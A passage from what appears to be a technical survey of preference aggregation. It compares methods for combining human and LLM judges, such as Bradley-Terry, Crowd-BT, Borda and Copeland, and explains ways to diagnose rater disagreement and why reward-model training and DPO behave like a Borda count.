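| Average win probability | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| Bradley-Terry on yes-or-no answers | 0.473 | 0.573 |
| Crowd-BT | 0.484 | not reported |
| Bradley-Terry on probabilities | 0.494 | 0.585 |
| BT-sigma | 0.505 | 0.599 |
| Best single judge (Gemma-2-9B) | 0.504 | 0.637 |

The average win probability, which is a Borda count with fractional votes, comes last. This is probably because Qian and colleagues corrected for position bias before every Bradley-Terry fit but seem to have averaged the uncorrected probabilities. The Bradley-Terry model itself probably doesn't explain the difference. When judges compare every pair equally often, a plain Bradley-Terry fit ranks items by total wins, so fitting it to the probabilities should give the same ranking as averaging them if both use the same data.

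The plain fit to probabilities is therefore the fairer comparison with a Borda count. BT-sigma improved on the plain fit by 0.011 on SummEval and 0.014 on Topical-Chat. On a third benchmark, NovelEval, the gain was 0.016, but Qian and colleagues used only seven of its 21 questions because the judges' answers to the others were close to random. Most of the gain on SummEval came from ratings of coherence, and BT-sigma did slightly worse than the plain fit on factual consistency. The significance tests compare BT-sigma with the average win probability, so they don't show whether its lead over the plain fit could be due to chance.

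On Topical-Chat, Gemma-2-9B did better alone than any way of combining all eight judges. Being sure which judge is best requires human ratings, although the fitted σₖ gives some indication. Its inverse correlated with the judges' accuracy at 0.72 on SummEval and 0.67 on Topical-Chat.

Ahn used larger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and drew 100 random panels of five judges from a pool of ten. The judges scored each item separately, usually from 1 to 5, rather than comparing pairs, so the natural baseline is the mean score. Ahn's method, AGORA, estimates each judge's reliability, corrects for the judge's leniency, and uses ratings of one quality to improve the estimates of related ones. The third benchmark in this table, WMT22, consists of English-to-German translations.

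| Method | SummEval, 50 items | SummEval, all 1,600 | Topical-Chat, 50 items | Topical-Chat, all 360 | WMT22, 50 items | WMT22, all 19,725 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.518 | 0.543 | 0.715 | 0.703 | 0.441 | 0.434 |
| Mean without the highest and lowest score | 0.536 | 0.558 | 0.718 | 0.705 | 0.439 | 0.438 |
| Mean without the judge who agrees least with the others | 0.538 | 0.562 | 0.719 | 0.710 | 0.452 | 0.437 |
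| AGORA | 0.545 | 0.568 | 0.728 | 0.729 | 0.450 | 0.439 |

AGORA beat the mean by 0.005 to 0.027, and did so in at least 95% of the panels on every benchmark. The 100 panels overlap heavily because they come from the same ten judges, so their results are not independent. Leaving out the judge who agrees least with the others gave about three quarters of AGORA's gain on SummEval, and did slightly better than AGORA on the small sets of translations.

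Only part of AGORA's gain comes from modeling reliability. On 50 SummEval items, correcting for leniency raised the correlation from 0.518 to 0.527, weighting judges by reliability raised it to 0.540, and linking the four qualities raised it to 0.545. On all three full benchmarks, the typical panel did at least as well as the best of the ten judges, unlike Qian and colleagues' panel on Topical-Chat.

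Ahn also converted the scores into pairwise comparisons, so plain Bradley-Terry can be compared with a version that has a scale for each judge. The scales raised the correlation by 0.011 to 0.015 on SummEval and Topical-Chat, close to the gain Qian and colleagues found. They made almost no difference on 50 translations and lowered the correlation from 0.359 to 0.349 on the full set. That set has about 195 million possible pairs, and Ahn sampled only 25,000, so each translation appeared in two or three comparisons on average.

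### When weighting the raters pays

An example from Ahn helps explain why the gains are often small. Five judges rate the same items, and their ratings correlate with true quality at 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. If their errors are independent and normally distributed, the ideal weight for a judge with correlation r is proportional to r/(1 − r²), so the best judge counts almost five times as much as the worst. The weighted average then has a correlation of 0.89 with true quality, compared with 0.86 for the plain mean.

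Even knowing the judges' reliability perfectly would therefore add only 0.03. If the correlations ranged from 0.5 to 0.7 instead, the weighted average would reach 0.867 and the mean 0.860. Ahn proved that when judges differ only slightly, the loss from weighting them equally grows with the square of their spread.

Weighting helps much more when some raters are guessing. If five judges each have a correlation of 0.6 with true quality, their plain mean has a correlation of 0.86. Adding five judges who answer at random lowers this to 0.72, while ideal weighting gives those judges zero weight and keeps the correlation at 0.86.

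Weighting raters helps even more when some of them are usually wrong, as long as the fitted model can identify them. Chen and colleagues simulated 100 items and 100 raters, with ten raters judging each of 400 random pairs. They varied the raters' average probability of agreeing with the true order and measured accuracy the same way as for the texts.

| Raters' average agreement | Plain Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT, trusting start | Crowd-BT, after five known answers per rater |
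|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 0.882 | 0.899 | 0.899 |
| 0.83 | 0.890 | 0.918 | 0.917 |
| 0.67 | 0.800 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| 0.50 | 0.542 | 0.849 | 0.850 |
| 0.33 | 0.171 | 0.109 | 0.897 |
| 0.17 | 0.144 | 0.122 | 0.878 |

With good raters, Crowd-BT gained two or three percentage points, not much more than on the real texts. When average agreement was 0.50, it gained about 31 points. At that level, right and wrong answers nearly cancel out in the plain fit, but Crowd-BT can reverse the votes of raters who are usually wrong. Crowd-BT starts by trusting the raters, and this may have worked here by luck, because the plain fit happened to lean slightly towards the true order. Had it leaned the other way, Crowd-BT could easily have produced the reverse order.

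When most of the raters were wrong, Crowd-BT's accuracy was 0.109, meaning it put 89% of the pairs in the wrong order. Reversing its ranking would have given an accuracy of 0.891. The fit had separated the two kinds of raters well but treated the inaccurate ones as reliable, and the five known answers corrected this. Chen and colleagues think such bad crowds are rare in practice. The simulated raters made the kind of errors that Crowd-BT assumes, which real raters may not.

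The number of raters per item matters too, because independent errors tend to cancel out in a large group even with equal weights. If each of Ahn's five judges were replaced by ten copies with independent errors, the plain mean of the 50 ratings would correlate with true quality at 0.983, and the ideal weights would raise that only to 0.987.

This may be why the Borda count did so well with 78 students per task. Most of their independent errors would have cancelled out, so the remaining errors were probably shared by many students. Weighting can remove a shared error only if the raters who avoid it also stand out as more reliable.

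In another simulation, Chen and colleagues divided 4,000 answers among pairs in different ways. When one rater judged each of 4,000 pairs, Crowd-BT raised the accuracy from 0.849 to 0.955. When 20 raters judged each of 200 pairs, it raised the accuracy only from 0.745 to 0.793. Part of the difference is because 200 pairs provide little information about the order of 100 items, whoever judges them. Still, for an analyst with a fixed budget who plans to model reliability, the result favours asking about many different pairs over asking many raters about the same few.

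Each rater also has to give enough answers for the model to estimate their reliability. Xie and colleagues proved that if raters differ in reliability, a correct model with a precision for each rater gives more precise scores than one that ignores the differences. But this result applies to very large samples. With less data, errors in the estimated weights can reduce accuracy by more than the weighting improves it.

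Ahn calculated how many items the estimated weights need to beat the plain mean for the five judges with correlations from 0.4 to 0.8. In theory, they have an even chance with 23 items and a 90% chance with 53. In simulations, they beat the mean 47% of the time with 25 items and 96% of the time with 100. Halving the spread between the judges would roughly quadruple the number of items needed, so an analyst with judges this similar to one another and only a few dozen items may do just as well with the mean.

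## Checking whether raters err, disagree or share a bias

Most of the models so far assume that raters share one order and make independent mistakes about it. Analysts with an answer key can check whether the fitted order is right, but most don't have one. They have to work out from the raters' answers, or from a few extra questions, whether the raters are making mistakes, want different things or share a misconception.

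### A minority with the opposite order

Suppose ten people compare three desserts in pairs. Six prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, and the other four have the opposite preferences, so each pair splits 6–4. A plain Bradley-Terry fit gives A a 57% chance of beating B and a 63% chance of beating C, which is a fair description of a divided group.

Crowd-BT gives each rater a probability of agreeing with the true preference, which changes the result here. The fit starts with every probability at 1, so the first scores slightly favour A. It then finds the probability that best fits each rater's answers. This stays at 1 for the six raters, who always chose the dessert with the higher score, but falls to 0 for the four who never did. Their votes for C then count as votes for A, as if all ten raters had ranked the desserts ABC. With one virtual win and one virtual loss per dessert to keep the scores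 finite, A has a 92% chance of beating B and a 99% chance of beating C.

An analyst who only wants the order won't notice the inversion, since the result is ABC either way. But the inverted votes make the margins badly wrong. They give A, B and C Borda totals of 20, 10 and 0, while the original votes give 12, 10 and 8.

The second fit has a far higher likelihood. The best plain Bradley-Terry scores give the 30 answers a probability of about one in 600 million, while Crowd-BT can bring that probability as close to 1 as we like by spreading the scores further apart. An agreement of 0 turns each probability P into 1 − P, and so does reversing the sign of every score. A rater who always picks the worse dessert therefore gives the same answers as a rater with the opposite taste. Crowd-BT correctly separates the second camp from the first, but counts its members' answers as votes for the desserts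 they like least. A model that allows only positive reliabilities has a similar problem, because it gives these four raters almost no weight, which leaves six who agree completely.

Real camps rarely disagree on every pair. Everyone might prefer accurate answers to inaccurate ones but disagree about length. If the four agree with the six on half the pairs and oppose them on the rest, Crowd-BT estimates their agreement at near 0.5 and gives their votes little weight, even on the pairs where everyone agrees.

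An analyst who knows which rater gave each answer can detect opposed camps. The reliability estimates cluster near 0 and 1, and some raters agree with each other less than half the time. Raters who make independent errors about one order, and do no worse than guessing, should agree at least half the time. If two camps hold opposite orders and everyone follows their own camp's order on 90% of pairs, two members of the same camp agree on 82% of pairs and two members of different camps on 18%.

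Four raters who misread the instructions and picked the worse dessert each time would produce the same numbers. A few questions with undisputed answers can distinguish them from raters who simply like C. Only raters who misread the instructions will choose a burnt dessert over a fresh one.

### What a forced choice hides

Many datasets don't record who gave which answer, and then even this trace is gone. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out exactly what anonymous comparisons can reveal when raters have to pick one of two options. Count a choice of the first option as +1 and of the second as −1, and let m be the average answer that one rater would give if asked again and again. Three quantities then describe a question:

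- The average preference, μ, is the mean of m over all raters.
- The persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of m over all raters. It is zero if everyone has the same m, however noisy their answers are.
- The indifferent share, α, is the proportion of responses with no real preference behind them.

Saravanan and colleagues assume that a rater with no preference tosses a fair coin when forced to choose. The share of raters who pick the first option is then (1 + μ)/2, which doesn't depend on τ or α. Anonymous forced choices therefore reveal the average preference and nothing else. The other two quantities can take any values that satisfy

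α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

A 60–40 split means that μ is 0.2, so τ could be anywhere from 0 to 0.96 and α anywhere from 0 to 0.8. Every rater might choose the first option six times in ten. Or 60% of raters might always want the first option and 40% always want the second. Or 80% might have no preference, while the other 20% all want the first. More answers of the same kind would make the 60% estimate more precise but wouldn't help to choose between these explanations.

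For an even split, two extra questions are enough to separate the three extreme cases:

| | Two raters disagree | One rater, asked twice, gives different answers | Raters choose "no preference" if they can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is torn | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody cares | 50% | 50% | 100% |

### Asking twice and allowing "no preference"

Repeat questions measure persistent disagreement through a simple formula. Multiply two answers together, and the product is +1 if they match and −1 if they don't, so its average is 1 minus twice the rate of disagreement. For two different raters, the average product is μ². For the same rater asked twice it is the average of m², which equals μ² + τ. Subtracting one from the other gives

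disagreement between raters − disagreement within a rater = τ/2

Suppose two raters disagree half the time, but a rater who answers the same question twice changes the answer only 10% of the time. The gap is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so τ is 0.8, out of a maximum of 1. Two equal, opposing camps would produce these figures if members gave their camp's answer about 95% of the time. If raters also contradicted themselves half the time, the gap would be zero and there would be no lasting disagreement.

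The estimate needs a fair amount of data. If 100 raters answer one evenly split question twice, the standard error of τ is about 0.06 when τ is 0.8 and about 0.1 when τ is 0. Because the formula is linear, an analyst can average the gap over many questions, each with only a few repeats, to estimate the average persistent disagreement across a dataset.

The formula assumes that the two answers are independent once we know the rater, but they can be dependent if the rater remembers the first answer. Suppose a rater chooses by tossing a coin, but half the time remembers the first answer and repeats it the second time. The two answers then differ only 25% of the time, and the formula gives a τ of 0.5 when the true value is zero. The repeat should therefore come late enough for the rater to have forgotten the first answer.

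Repeating a question can't distinguish a rater who doesn't care from one who is torn, because both change their answers half the time. If raters are offered a "no preference" button, the share of responses that use it is a direct measure of α. The button alone doesn't measure τ, so an analyst who wants all three quantities needs both the button and repeated questions.

Saravanan and colleagues checked this on three kinds of simulated questions: those that called for averaging away the noise, treating raters separately, or asking a better question. All three kinds had the same anonymous forced-choice data, and a rule that used only those data chose the right response about as often as chance. Adding repeats identified the questions with lasting disagreement, and adding a "no preference" option identified those with a lot of indifference. Only the two together reliably identified all three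 kinds. The simulation followed the theory's assumptions, so it doesn't show how well real raters fit them.

The simplest Bradley-Terry fit counts each "no preference" answer as half a win for both items, which gives the correct average preference but discards α. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) instead extends the Bradley-Terry model to treat ties as a separate outcome. In either case, the "no preference" answers combine people who think the options are equally good, people who can't compare them and people who would rather not answer.

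A large τ doesn't show what the raters disagree about either. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. They point out that all three can be perfectly consistent, so repeat questions would suggest a firm difference in values when the real problem is a vague instruction. Interviews with raters can reveal this, as can statistical tests of whether a question works differently for different groups. If the instruction is at fault, the remedy is to rewrite it.

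### Why three options reveal more than two

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, proved a related result about groups with different tastes. In their model, each rater scores responses by weighting features such as relevance and style. If half the raters have one set of weights and half have the opposite, the raters split evenly on every pair, because an item's advantage in one half cancels its disadvantage in the other. When each rater judges only one pair, the two groups look the same as raters with no preferences, however many raters there are.

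Asking each rater to pick the best of three removes this ambiguity. Suppose the first camp gives A, B and C Bradley-Terry weights of 4, 2 and 1, and the second gives them 1, 2 and 4. Every pair then splits 50–50 in the pooled data. When choosing from all three, raters in the first camp pick A, B and C with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and those in the second with 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Averaging the two camps gives 36% for A, 29% for B and 36% for C. Raters with no preferences would choose each item a third of the time, so the shortage of votes for B shows that there are two camps.

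The pooled choices break Luce's choice axiom, although every individual rater follows it. Under the axiom, three items that are evenly matched in pairs should each get a third of the votes. Pooled data can therefore break the axiom because raters have different tastes, as well as because some items are near-copies, like the red and blue buses.

A general theorem from econometrics shows that, with unlimited raters who each choose once from three or more options, we can recover the whole distribution of tastes without assuming its shape in advance. The options must vary enough in their features, and a rater's tastes must not influence which options that rater sees. A mild technical condition also rules out distributions with too many extreme tastes.

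Pairwise comparisons can also work if each rater judges many varied pairs and the analyst knows which answers came from the same rater. The dessert example met both conditions, so its two camps were easy to find. But the number of pairs needed from each rater grows with the number of features in the model, and a realistic model of responses to prompts may have very many features.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. They collected one answer from each user and fitted a separate language model for each group they detected. For the two opposed personalities, the best-matching model predicted preferences with 58% accuracy when users chose from three options, and with 52% and 55% accuracy when they chose from two. Training on the true group labels, with more data, gave 76% and 77%. Three-way choices therefore helped,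 but recovering a distribution from limited data is much harder than identifying it in theory.

### Fitting more than one order

A mixture model can keep opposed camps apart by fitting a separate order for each. *Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences* (2020) sets out the usual procedure for Plackett-Luce raters, which alternates between two steps. The first step calculates the probability that each rater belongs to each group, given the current scores:

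probability of group 1 = share of group 1 × P(ranking under group 1) / the same product summed over all groups

The second step sets each group's share to the average of these probabilities. It also refits each group's scores, weighting each rater by their probability of belonging to that group.

Suppose the two camps, with weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1, 2, 4, have current shares of 60% and 40%. A rater who answers ABC has a 92% probability of belonging to the first camp, since that ranking is eight times as probable there. A second, independent ranking of ABC from the same rater would raise the probability to 99%. A rater who answers CBA has an 84% probability of belonging to the second camp. The model produces an order and an estimated size for each camp, without treating raters in the minority as unreliable.

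The analyst has to choose the number of groups and can't rely on likelihood alone, because adding a group never makes the best fit worse. A model with one group per rater could fit the data almost perfectly. *Modeling Preferences* (2023), which models both rankings and numerical ratings, puts a prior on the number of groups, so its estimate depends partly on that prior. If tastes vary continuously, there is no true number of groups, although a few groups may still be a useful summary. Chidambaram and colleagues also assume separate groups and defend them in the same way.

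Knowing the correct number of groups may not be enough to identify them. Three items can be ranked in six orders, which gives five independent frequencies. Three Plackett-Luce groups have eight unknowns, namely two score differences for each group and two group shares, so many different sets of groups would fit the same frequencies. Longer rankings and several answers from each rater both help.

The result also depends on the starting point. If two groups start with identical scores, every rater belongs equally to both, the second step gives both the same new scores, and they never separate. Chidambaram and colleagues instead start from a rough clustering of the raters' answers, but they warn that the procedure can still stop at a wrong solution. An analyst can run it from several starting points and check whether the same groups keep appearing.

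### Raters who agree with themselves

Repeating questions can also improve the weighting of raters when there is a correct order. Miller and Steyvers (2017), in *Leveraging Response Consistency within Individuals to Improve Group Accuracy for Rank-Ordering Problems*, asked 120 students to order eight lists of ten items, such as US presidents and European cities. The students then ordered some sports teams as a distraction and were asked, without warning, to order the eight lists again. The items started in a new random arrangement each time.

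Students whose two orders were far apart also tended to be far from the truth. The correlation between the two distances was 0.51 for the first answer and 0.55 for the second, and the pattern appeared on every list. Combining a student's two orders slightly reduced the typical Kendall distance from the truth, averaged over the lists, to 11.9, compared with 12.5 for the first answer and 12.7 for the second.

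Miller and Steyvers then gave each student a weight in the Borda count of 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance between that student's two orders. A student who gave the same order twice had a weight of 1, and one whose orders were nine swaps apart had a weight of 0.1. The weighted count did at least as well as the ordinary one on six of the eight lists. It did worse on the presidents, where most students were nearly right, because the formula halves a student's weight for a single swap. It also did worse on European cities, because few students knew the answer.

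A Thurstone model gave the best results overall, and no other model beat it on any list. It gives each student one error width per list, which determines how far the student's orders are from the common scores and from each other. The model did better than a version that used the same answers but treated the second set as coming from 120 new people, so the improvement came from knowing which two orders belonged to the same person.

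Self-consistency has an advantage over agreement with the group, because it doesn't penalise dissent. In the dessert example, the four would repeat their answers as reliably as the six, so weighting raters by consistency alone would leave the split at 60–40 and reduce the influence only of people who answered at random. But self-consistency can't detect a firmly held mistake, since someone who is sure that the Congo is longer than the Nile will give that answer both times.

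### Inconsistency in feedback data

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two datasets of human feedback on AI. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses, sometimes the same response more than once. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. When two prompts asked for the same thing in different words, 17% of the rating pairs differed by more than 30 points. One person rated one version of a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor 100 and another version 0.

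PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues devised an inconsistency ratio. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and used only raters who had rated at least five prompts in a theme. For each rater and theme, the ratio is

variance of the rater's ratings within the theme / expected variance for a random set of the same rater's ratings

Each random set has the same number of prompts as the theme and is drawn from the same rater, since some people use more of the scale than others. Suppose someone's ratings of privacy prompts have a variance of 200, while random sets of that person's ratings have an average variance of 800. The ratio is 0.25, so this person rates privacy prompts much more alike than prompts in general. A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings vary about as much within the theme as they do in random sets.

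Most raters had an average ratio below 1, so their ratings had some structure. The averages formed a continuous spread, with no separate clusters of good and bad raters. This is evidence against a sharp division between raters who know something and raters who guess, at least for judgements of harm. Age, education, politics and other personal characteristics barely predicted a person's ratio, so a company couldn't use them to screen out inconsistent raters.

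The ratio measures inconsistency less directly than a repeat question does, because some of the variation it picks up may be good judgement. A theme can contain both mild and serious prompts, and a careful rater who distinguishes between them will have a higher ratio than one who gives every prompt the same number.

Removing inconsistent raters also shifts the results in one direction. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly sampled five raters per prompt. Compared with sampling from everyone, sampling only the consistent half changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts, and sampling only the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The paper reports that filtering out inconsistent raters flips 18.6% of verdicts, but that would match the two counts added together if there were about 150 prompts,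 so the filter alone may flip closer to 11%. These results don't show that the stricter verdicts are more correct. An analyst who filters by consistency should compare the results before and after, because filtering may remove more raters from one side of a real disagreement.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing each rater 5% to 8% of their items again, at least 20 items later and preferably in another session. At 50 cents an answer, repeating 5% of 10,000 answers adds $250 to a cost of $5,000. They advise at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which still gives only a rough estimate of the rater's consistency. With 20 repeats, a rater who would match earlier answers 90% of the time could easily score anywhere from 80% to 100%.

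### Mistakes that raters share

If all the raters share a false belief, they agree with each other, give the same answers when asked again and form a single group, so none of the checks above would detect the error. Only information from outside the group, such as the known true order of a few items, can reveal it.

A mistake that only some raters share can be easier to see. In *The Wisdom of Crowds with Communication* (Miller and Steyvers, 2011), some students seem to have ordered books such as *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* by when the films came out, while others used the books' release dates. This produced two competing orders for a question with one correct answer. A mixture model might well find both orders, but it couldn't distinguish a difference in taste from a misconception.

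That study was mainly about what happens when raters see each other's work. In it, 172 students worked on the 17 ordering tasks that Steyvers and colleagues had used earlier. Each student did about half the tasks alone and started the rest from the previous student's final order, which they could change. On the presidents task, one student's order was nine swaps from the true order, and four students later it was two swaps away.

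| Average Kendall distance from the truth | Working alone | Starting from the previous student's order |
|---|---|---|
| Individual students | 14.4 | 9.8 |
| Borda count of all students | 8.0 | 6.8 |

Passing orders along improved the group's answer on 11 tasks and worsened it on four. The distance fell from 21 to 13 for the Super Bowl task but rose from 12 to 17 for world cities. It also rose, from 5 to 7, for the books, where the students were divided about which dates to use. All the students did their independent tasks first, so practice may explain some of the overall gain.

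Communication can therefore make a group more accurate, but it makes agreement much weaker evidence of accuracy. If a student submits the previous student's order unchanged, a model that infers reliability from agreement may overrate both students. Miller and Steyvers handled this with a version of the Thurstone model in which each student combines their own impressions with the order they received. An analyst can fit such a model only if they know who saw whose answers.

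Correlated errors also limit how much a larger group can help. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of r, the average of n raters is as accurate as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent raters. With a correlation of 0.3, ten raters are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to only 3.3. A model that assumes the thousand are independent would produce intervals about 17 times too narrow.

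### Judgement that drifts

A rater's standards can also change during the work. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that sustained stress, for instance from also reviewing disturbing material, may change which AI responses raters prefer. Stressed raters may come to favor, perhaps, responses that offer strong emotional support straight away.

In their model, the chance of preferring one response to another depends on the rater's state, and the pooled data reflect the average over the raters' states. If states vary at random around a stable preference, their effect is ordinary noise, which more answers reduce, but a lasting shift in one direction doesn't average out. Suppose 60% of rested raters prefer a blunt answer to a comforting one, but only 40% of strained raters do. If half the comparisons come from strained raters, the pooled data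 will show an even split, and collecting more comparisons in the same way won't change that.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk don't report evidence that this has happened. Their paper proposes a hypothesis with five testable predictions and a plan for a pilot study. Most public evidence about strain comes from content moderation, with much less about people who rank responses. Datasets often include the time of each answer but usually leave out breaks, workload and what else the rater had seen that day.

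The timing of repeat questions affects what they reveal about drift. If a rater answers a question twice in the same strained session, the answers will tend to match, and the effect of strain will look like a persistent preference. If the sessions are days apart and the rater's state has changed, the same effect will look like self-contradiction. If everyone is under strain for the whole project, neither kind of repeat will reveal it, and the analyst would need answers to the same questions from people working under better conditions.

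### Checks to run before trusting the aggregate

An analyst can build most of these checks into data collection at modest cost:

- **Repeat some questions in a later session.** If raters contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other, pooling more answers is reasonable, provided they care about the question. If they contradict each other much more often, a single order will misrepresent some of them.
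- **Offer "no preference".** If many raters choose it, the items may be too similar or the question too vague, and forcing a choice would add only noise.
- **Look at the reliability estimates before letting a model reverse anyone's votes.** Estimates that gather near 0 and 1 suggest opposed camps or misread instructions.
- **Include a few questions with undisputed answers.** Raters at the low end who fail them have probably misunderstood the task, and it makes sense to correct or drop their votes. If they pass, the analyst should treat their dissent as real. If nearly everyone fails, the group shares a mistake that no weighting can fix.
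- **Fit two or three groups from several starting points.** If the same groups keep appearing and their members answer repeats consistently, report an order for each group. If the groups change with every start, the data don't support dividing the raters.
- **Ask a few raters in each camp what they thought the question meant.** If they understood it differently, rewrite the instructions and collect the answers again.
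- **Compare answers by date, team and previous task, and record who could see whose answers.** A shift that follows working conditions points to drift. Raters who saw each other's answers shouldn't count as independent.

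## What training on pooled human feedback computes

A reward model trained on many people's comparisons also produces an aggregate ranking, although developers usually describe the training as estimation. The loss function determines how conflicting answers are combined. Under ideal conditions, the rewards order the responses to a prompt by Borda count, so the reward model has that rule's strengths and weaknesses.

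### One loss for every rater

Developers usually start from a pretrained language model. They remove its final layer, which predicts the next piece of text, and attach one that outputs a single number, the reward r. Each comparison in the training data then adds this term to the loss:

log(1 + e^−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))

The term is 0.31 if the chosen response's reward is 1 higher than the other's, 0.69 if the rewards are equal, and 1.31 if it is 1 lower. Training adjusts the network to minimise the total. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that each term is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability of the rater's choice. Minimising the total is therefore maximum likelihood estimation, with the reward as the latent score.

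The formula is the plain Bradley-Terry model, which has no term for the rater and so treats all raters as equally reliable and sharing one set of scores. Suppose 100 people compare two responses and 60 choose the first. The loss is smallest when the first response's reward is 0.41 higher than the second's, because the model then gives the first a 60% chance of winning. This gap is the same whether all 100 people are undecided or two camps of 60 and 40 hold firm opposite views.

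A reward model computes each response's score from its text, whereas an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit estimates a separate score for each item. Training a reward model on a comparison of two responses therefore also changes the rewards of others. Developers need this because raters see only a tiny share of the responses a language model can write. In the simplest version, a neural network converts a response into a list of features (4,096 numbers for the LLaMA 7B model), and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Liu and colleagues point out that fitting the weights is then logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features.

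### Splitting rankings into pairs

Some raters rank several responses at once. According to Halpern and colleagues, developers often convert these rankings into pairwise comparisons. An early example is InstructGPT (2022), OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. A ranking of four responses becomes six comparisons, and each adds a term to the loss.

The loss treats the pairwise comparisons taken from a ranking as independent. If three responses have Plackett-Luce weights of 4, 2 and 1, independent comparisons would form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) 18% of the time, which can't happen in a ranking. Splitting rankings into pairs also gives long rankings a lot of influence. A rater who ranks eight responses contributes 28 comparisons, while one who ranks four contributes six. Plackett-Luce would treat the first ranking as seven choices and the second as three.

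Splitting rankings into pairs also discards the record of which answers came from the same rater. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) cites a finding that analysts need rankings of three or more responses to identify different types of rater. A developer who collects such rankings but keeps only anonymous pairs loses the information needed to identify those types.

### Why the rewards follow the Borda count

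The proof covers one prompt and a fixed set of responses, each of which can have any score. We assume that raters compare every pair equally often, and that there are enough answers to know, for each pair, the share of raters who prefer one response to the other.

1. At the lowest loss, a tiny change to any one score makes no difference to the total. Setting the slope for response i to zero gives: the sum of P(i over j) in the data = the sum of 1 / (1 + e^−(uᵢ − uⱼ)), where both sums run over all the other responses j. In other words, each response's actual wins equal its expected wins, which is also the condition at which Zermelo's method stops.
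2. Add ½ to both sides, as if each response had also tied with itself. The logistic function of zero is ½, so the right-hand side is now a sum over all the responses, including i. Call it F(uᵢ), where F(t) is the sum of 1 / (1 + e^−(t − uⱼ)) over every j.
3. F is the same function for every response, and it always rises with t. A response therefore has a higher score than another exactly when it has more wins.

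The wins in step 1 are the average number of responses that a rater places below i, which is i's Borda count per rater. A penalty on squared scores adds another increasing term to F, so the order stays the same. If some responses appear in comparisons more often than others, and the two responses in each pair are drawn independently, the proof gives a weighted Borda count, which ranks each response by its average win rate against a randomly drawn opponent.

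Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in step 1 to Zermelo in 1929. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Ford in 1957, but they all assumed that the Bradley-Terry model had generated the answers. In 2009, Anderson and three co-authors stated the equation's link with the Borda count without that assumption. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied this result to human feedback. They describe a rater's identity as "hidden context", which affects the answers but isn't an input to the reward model. More recent work, such as *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), treats the result as established.

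The result extends to direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026) show in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* that DPO has the same Bradley-Terry objective. A response's score depends on how much training has raised its probability relative to the starting model. If raters give full rankings and the starting model assigns all the responses equal probability, DPO orders them by Borda count.

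DPO's probabilities can still behave differently from those of a standard Borda lottery, which gives each response a probability based on its Borda count. Holliday and colleagues proved that DPO breaks two rules that the lottery satisfies. The rules are roughly that adding a rater who ranks a response first shouldn't make it less likely, and adding one who ranks it last shouldn't make it more likely.

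### A majority winner in second place

Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who prefer it to A | – | 40% | 40% |
| Share who prefer it to B | 60% | – | 0% |
| Share who prefer it to C | 60% | 100% | – |
| Borda average | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Fitted reward | −0.31 | 0 | −1.55 |

A is the majority winner, since it beats both B and C by 60 to 40. B gets the highest reward, because every rater prefers it to C, while only 60% prefer A to C. The fitted scores give A a 42% chance of beating B, although 60% of raters prefer A. More data would not change this, because no single set of scores can match all three win rates.

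If C is removed, A wins. Its reward is then 0.41 higher than B's, although no rater has changed their mind about either response.

A Plackett-Luce fit to the full rankings also puts B first, with weights of 0.53 for B, 0.32 for A and 0.15 for C, so splitting the rankings into pairs isn't why B wins. The Mallows model with the Kendall distance gives the ranking ABC. Whether A or B wins therefore depends on the model, as it did in the 21-voter election.

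The next stage of training can turn a small gap in reward into a large difference in behaviour. In the ideal case, it multiplies each response's original probability by e^(k × reward) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The constant k is larger when the developer allows the model to move further from its starting point. If A, B and C start out equally likely, B ends up with a probability of 51% and A with 38% when k is 1, compared with 95% and 5% when k is 10.

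Some developers avoid this outcome by taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the rewards, a practice Halpern and colleagues describe as common. The proof still applies, but each win rate is now 0 or 1, so a response's total is the number of rivals it beats by majority, which is the Copeland rule. In the example, A has two majority wins, B has one and C has none, so A comes first with or without C.

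The Copeland rule always puts a majority winner first, but it ignores the size of each majority, which made the ranking less accurate on Chen and colleagues' reading-difficulty data. It also needs several raters per pair, because with only one rater the "majority" is just that person's answer.

### Broad acceptability and strength of feeling

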